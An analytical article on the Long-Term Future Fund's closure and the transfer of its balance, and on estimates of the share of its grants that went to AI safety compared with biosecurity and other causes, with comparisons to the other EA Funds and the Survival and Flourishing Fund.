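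He wanted the successor to have a new name because the LTFF's reputation rested on the judgement of particular people, and a new team should earn its own. Giving What We Can likewise decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund.

The departing managers kept control of $2.8 million, about three quarters of the balance, and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had recently started. Evaluators there rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in that round, so the LTFF would supply at most about a fifth.

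Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the platform's founder, so Lightcone waived the 5% it would otherwise have charged in fees. One reader welcomed this but said the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Parikh defended the arrangement by arguing that donors had trusted these managers in particular, and that the LTFF could spend its balance this way without lowering its funding bar much.

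The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund so it could make grants before raising its own money. At the LTFF's recent pace of grantmaking, that would last about three months. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* presents the new fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it.

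## The share that went to AI safety

In 2018, 56% of the LTFF's grant money went to work explicitly about AI risk. By 2023–24, the share was about 88% of the money in its published grants. Across all four EA Funds the share was much smaller, perhaps 8% up to early 2021 and about a fifth in 2022, because the other three funds gave little directly to AI.

These figures come from classifying grants one at a time. When a donor asked for a breakdown by cause in the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager replied that he didn't have a good one but hoped to release more later. He also didn't know what fraction of applications outside AI and biosecurity the fund accepted.

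### Counting rules and two worked examples

The AI safety share is the money granted to AI safety divided by all money granted in the same period. The result depends on whether the analyst counts dollars or grants, and on how strictly they define AI safety. A strict count includes only grants explicitly about AI risk, while a broad one adds general work, such as career advice or forecasting, that partly serves AI safety. The analyst must also either leave out private grants or guess what they were for.

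The LTFF made only nine grants in 2018, so that year is easy to check. Five were explicitly about AI:

- $528,994 to MIRI, in two grants
- $21,000 for an AI summer school
- $10,000 to Ought, a research organisation
- $4,500 for an AI safety "unconference"

These five grants total $564,494, or 56% of the year's $1,012,502. The share is also 56% by number of grants (five of nine).

The share depends much more on how strictly one counts AI safety grants. The remaining money went to the Center for Applied Rationality ($174,021), the research foundation Forethought ($162,537), the career advice service 80,000 Hours ($91,450) and an online forecasting community ($20,000). A broad count that includes all of these except Forethought gives 84%. The strict figure also depends heavily on MIRI, which received 94% of the AI money.

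The second half of 2021 is harder to classify. In their December 2021 report, Bergal and colleagues describe 32 grants, two of which private funders paid for. The other 30 divide as follows:

| August to December 2021 | Grants | Amount | Share of dollars | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 14 | $1,114,075 | 67% | 47% |
| Biosecurity | 6 | $352,010 | 21% | 20% |
| Other | 10 | $199,017 | 12% | 33% |

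AI safety received two thirds of the money but fewer than half of the grants, mainly because two large grants made up half of the AI safety total. The LTFF gave $305,000 to a summer fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI alignment, and $250,000 for a software library of machine learning algorithms with safety and fairness guarantees.

Some grants could go in more than one row. The fund paid $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship in "solving problems-we-don't-understand", in which the apprentice would work with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Habryka supported the grant because he thought highly of Wentworth's alignment work, but the table lists it as "other", based on its stated purpose. Counting it as AI safety would raise the AI share to 70%. A $70,000 grant paid David Manheim to work on biological risks and to set up a longtermist organisation in Israel.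 The table lists all of it as biosecurity.

The 30 grants add up to $416,475 less than the total the fund reported. Two grantees wanted no public report, and the total may also include the privately funded grants. The strict share falls to 54% if none of the missing money went to AI and rises to 74% if all of it did.

### The rising share from 2022

The same strict rule, applied to the later grant lists, shows AI taking a growing share:

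| Period | Published grants | AI | Biosecurity | Other | AI share by number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.0 million | 56% | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| August to December 2021 | $1.7 million | 67% | 21% | 12% | 47% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $10.0 million | 77% | 3% | 20% | 74% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $4.9 million | 88% | 3% | 8% | 81% |

Hundreds of these grants have only a one-line description, so the percentages could easily be off by a few points. For example, a $68,750 fellowship in European technology policy counts as "other" because its description doesn't mention AI, though it may well have been largely about AI.

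Most of the rise within the third period came at the end of 2022. AI received 75% of the published money that year and 86% in the first four months of 2023. In February 2022, two of the year's largest grants went to projects outside AI: $250,000 for a conference and $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where people bet play money. Without them, AI's share for 2022 would have been 79%. The higher funding bar may also have excluded more of the general projects, but nothing the managers published shows whether it did.

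Private grants make the exact shares uncertain. From January 2022 to April 2023, the share that went to AI was between 68%, if none of the unreported money went to AI, and 80%, if all of it did. For the following eleven months, the range was 80% to 89%. The two ranges meet only at 80%, so private grants are very unlikely to account for the whole increase.

Some of the unreported money probably went to AI. A reader of the report by Zhang and colleagues asked why almost all of its AI grants were for technical work and so few were for policy. A manager answered that the fund received few policy applications, partly because established policy organisations could take on junior people. He added that the effective altruism "brand" made it difficult to publicise the fund's policy grants.

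### McAleese's estimates

Stephen McAleese produced the best-known outside estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he last updated in January 2025. He analysed the main funders' grant databases and counted only work on risks from advanced AI, leaving out subjects such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. He also subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting the same money twice in his figures for the whole field.

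He estimated that the LTFF had spent about $20 million since 2017, about $10 million of it "related to AI safety". For 2023, he put the fund's total at $6.67 million and the AI share at about two thirds, or $4.3 million. Longterm Wiki gives the same total for 2023, which may come from his estimate.

McAleese's cumulative figures are too low. The LTFF had granted about $25.8 million by March 2024, ten months before his last update. This total uses the listed and private grants for January 2022 to April 2023, which come to about $0.7 million less than the payments reported for those months. Private grants explain less than half of the $5.8 million gap between this total and his, and the rest may come from late database entries or from text he did not revise. His AI figure is further off. The AI grants that the fund published for January 2022 to March 2024 total about $12.1 million, more than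 he counted for the fund's whole history.

McAleese's 2023 estimate holds up better. The published AI grants dated 2023 come to about $4.4 million, or up to $4.7 million with a few that have no clear date. That is about 90% of all published grants for the year, which total about $5 million. McAleese compared a similar amount of AI money with a larger total, and some of the difference between the two totals may also have gone to AI. Two thirds is therefore closer to a minimum for 2023 than to a central estimate. He also expected the LTFF to spend over $5 million on AI safety in 2024, out of a planned $8.4 million, but the fund probably paid out little more than half of that planned total.

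Over its whole history to March 2024, the LTFF spent an estimated $19 million or so on AI safety, nearly three quarters of everything it paid out. This rough estimate puts AI's share at about half for 2019 and 2020, based on a classification of the early grants that a reader posted on the EA Forum. It assumes that the share was between 50% and 70% in the first seven months of 2021, and that in each later period unpublished grants followed the same pattern as published ones. Even if none of the unclassified or unpublished money, and none of the money from 2019 and 2020, went to AI, the share would still be just over half.

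### What the rest of the money bought

Most of the biosecurity money in late 2021 was a single LTFF grant of $250,000 to a Belgium-based applicant for a four-year biology degree at the University of California San Diego, including housing and meals. Without it, biosecurity's share for those months would have been 7% rather than 21%. Bergal expected the degree to improve the applicant's career and bring him closer to others working on the long-term future, and a biosecurity researcher had given him a good reference. But she worried that paying for undergraduate degrees could attract people who only pretended to care about the cause.

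Later biosecurity grants were mostly small. They paid for travel to meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, a history of American rules on dangerous pathogens, and $85,000 of research on using machine learning to detect genetic engineering. The last project uses AI to reduce a biological risk, so it counts as biosecurity. From May 2023 onward, one $127,000 stipend made up about three quarters of the biosecurity total.

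Few of the other grants were about particular catastrophes. One exception was $27,000 for Nick Wilson, a public health professor in New Zealand, to hire a researcher to study which islands could survive an event that blocked sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption. The study found that some could probably keep feeding their people through a nuclear winter, but that food alone would not guarantee the survival of a technological society if trade broke down.

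The Center for Election Science received $50,000 in 2020 and another $50,000 in 2021 to promote approval voting, in which voters can choose as many candidates as they like. Adam Gleave, the LTFF manager who evaluated the second grant, thought the system could favour candidates with broad appeal and make politics more stable. He had doubts about its effect on the distant future, since most local governments have little influence on that, and mainly hoped that larger institutions would copy a successful example. A representative of the centre objected that statewide ballot initiatives could already bring approval voting to federal elections. Gleave accepted this for Congress but doubted that approval voting would change presidential races while they had only two serious candidates.

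General community work received much more. A coordinator of rationality meetups, which are local gatherings of people interested in reasoning better, received $292,000 in three grants between December 2022 and March 2024. That is slightly more than the $287,000 total for all published biosecurity grants from January 2022 to April 2023.

### The dispute over other risks

Donors had questioned the fund's description of itself since its early years. Its website once stated that it addressed global catastrophic risks, "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". The reader who classified the early grants found that pandemics had received five grants worth $114,000, while AI had received about 19 times as much. By the same reader's count, Open Philanthropy spent only about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity. The reader thought that the website hid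 the fund's strong concentration on AI, which needed an explicit explanation.

EA Funds replied that it received few applications about pandemics, and that mentioning them less might reduce the number further. At least two people who helped run the fund were about equally keen on further grants in either field. The reader answered that it was more important to inform donors correctly, and that waiting for applications was a poor way to find biosecurity projects because few effective altruists worked in the area. EA Funds agreed with many of these points and promised improvements.

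In August 2025, FJehn (2025) made a related complaint in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*. FJehn wrote that the fund's website still invited applications on other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear conflict, but that recent grants went only to AI, biosecurity and community projects. FJehn and several acquaintances had applied with projects on those other risks, so a lack of applications did not seem to explain this.

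A manager confirmed that the fund rarely made grants outside AI and biosecurity, and that biosecurity grants had recently become relatively rare too. He did not want to rule out other areas, because the fund still occasionally supported forecasting, fieldbuilding and research on broad strategy. FJehn then asked more narrowly for the website to say that the fund did not really support work on climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids, nuclear weapons or supervolcanoes, so that applicants and managers would not waste their time. The manager offered to check whether the mix of causes differed much between applications and grants.

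The published lists mostly support FJehn. In 2022 the LTFF paid for a book about nuclear strikes ($5,000), research that combined nuclear risk with AI strategy ($40,250) and projects to help civilisation withstand disasters ($27,248). Together these made up about 1% of the money in that year's published grants. From May 2023 to March 2024 the only clear example is $16,000 for a wiki with instructions for rebuilding technology after a catastrophe, or 0.3%. The manager was right that the fund had not excluded such work, but an applicant would have learned more from these percentages than from the website. The percentages don't show whether the managers rejected good proposals or received weak ones, and only figures on applications by cause could.

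### A narrower fund

The Transformative AI Fund has largely removed this ambiguity. It supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where they involve AI, because its staff see fewer opportunities in those areas and have limited expertise in them, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. A project on AI tools that could help someone design a pathogen would fit, but the island study and general voting reform would not. EA Funds warns donors on the fund's page that the fund focuses "almost exclusively on AI and its implications" and advises people who doubt the importance of AI to give elsewhere.

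Almost every grant will therefore count as AI, but the AI safety share could still be below 100%. The fund also accepts projects on digital sentience, meaning the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally, and on how a future with advanced AI could go especially well. It expects both to be a small minority of its grants. The LTFF also made a few such grants, including $10,840 for a workshop on consciousness in AI systems. One reader asked how that would reduce existential risk, and a strict count excludes it. If the fund's planned reports combine these grants with AI safety grants in a single category called "AI", they will not show the AI safety share.

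Most of the LTFF's remaining money will also go to AI. In *Closing the LTFF*, Parikh wrote that most of the funding in the Lightcone Commons round would be aimed at shaping the development of advanced AI.

### The EAIF and the four funds together

The EAIF supported AI safety mostly by helping people who might later work on it. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) wrote in its first-quarter report that it would fund longtermist projects if the applicant had chosen the EAIF over the LTFF, if the work was a kind of infrastructure, or if it served several causes. The managers also tried to balance different views of what matters most.

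None of the 26 grants in that quarter was mainly about AI. The closest were $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on the United Kingdom's preparedness for extreme risks, and $30,000 for the YouTube channel Rational Animations. Buck Shlegeris, the manager who recommended the second grant, argued for it largely by comparing the channel with an existing one on AI safety. A broad count that includes both grants in full puts AI safety's share at 11% of the quarter's money.

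For September to December 2021, Daniel and colleagues list $200,000 for Cambridge Effective Altruism, which had set up AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course on AI safety. Shlegeris valued the course highly, but the grant paid for office space, staff and facilitators for a range of programmes. AI safety's share of the period's total is 8% if the whole grant counts and zero on a strict count. The EAIF also passed at least one AI application to the LTFF, which paid $44,552 for it in late 2021, so some of the clearest cases appear in the LTFF's figures.

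By February 2021, the four funds had granted $27.6 million, 15% of it through the LTFF. About half of the LTFF's grant money, roughly $2.2 million, had gone to AI, which is 8% of the four-fund total. Even if every LTFF grant and a tenth of the EAIF's were counted as AI, the share would be only 17%.

The share was higher in 2022, when the four funds granted over $35 million, according to EA Funds. The LTFF's published AI grants for that year come to $5.6 million, or 16%. If the same proportion of its unpublished grants went to AI, the share is about 19%. Counting everything the LTFF paid out as AI safety gives 26%, and adding a tenth of the EAIF's grants brings the upper limit to 29%. All these percentages may be slightly too high, since EA Funds gave only a minimum for the total.

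A donor who spread money across all four funds in 2022 was therefore giving mostly to causes other than AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is far more concentrated on AI. It allocated about $34 million in 2025, and an outside analyst put AI's share at 86%, halfway between a strict count of 82% and a broad count of 89%. The LTFF's share was similar in 2023–24, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away several times as much money.
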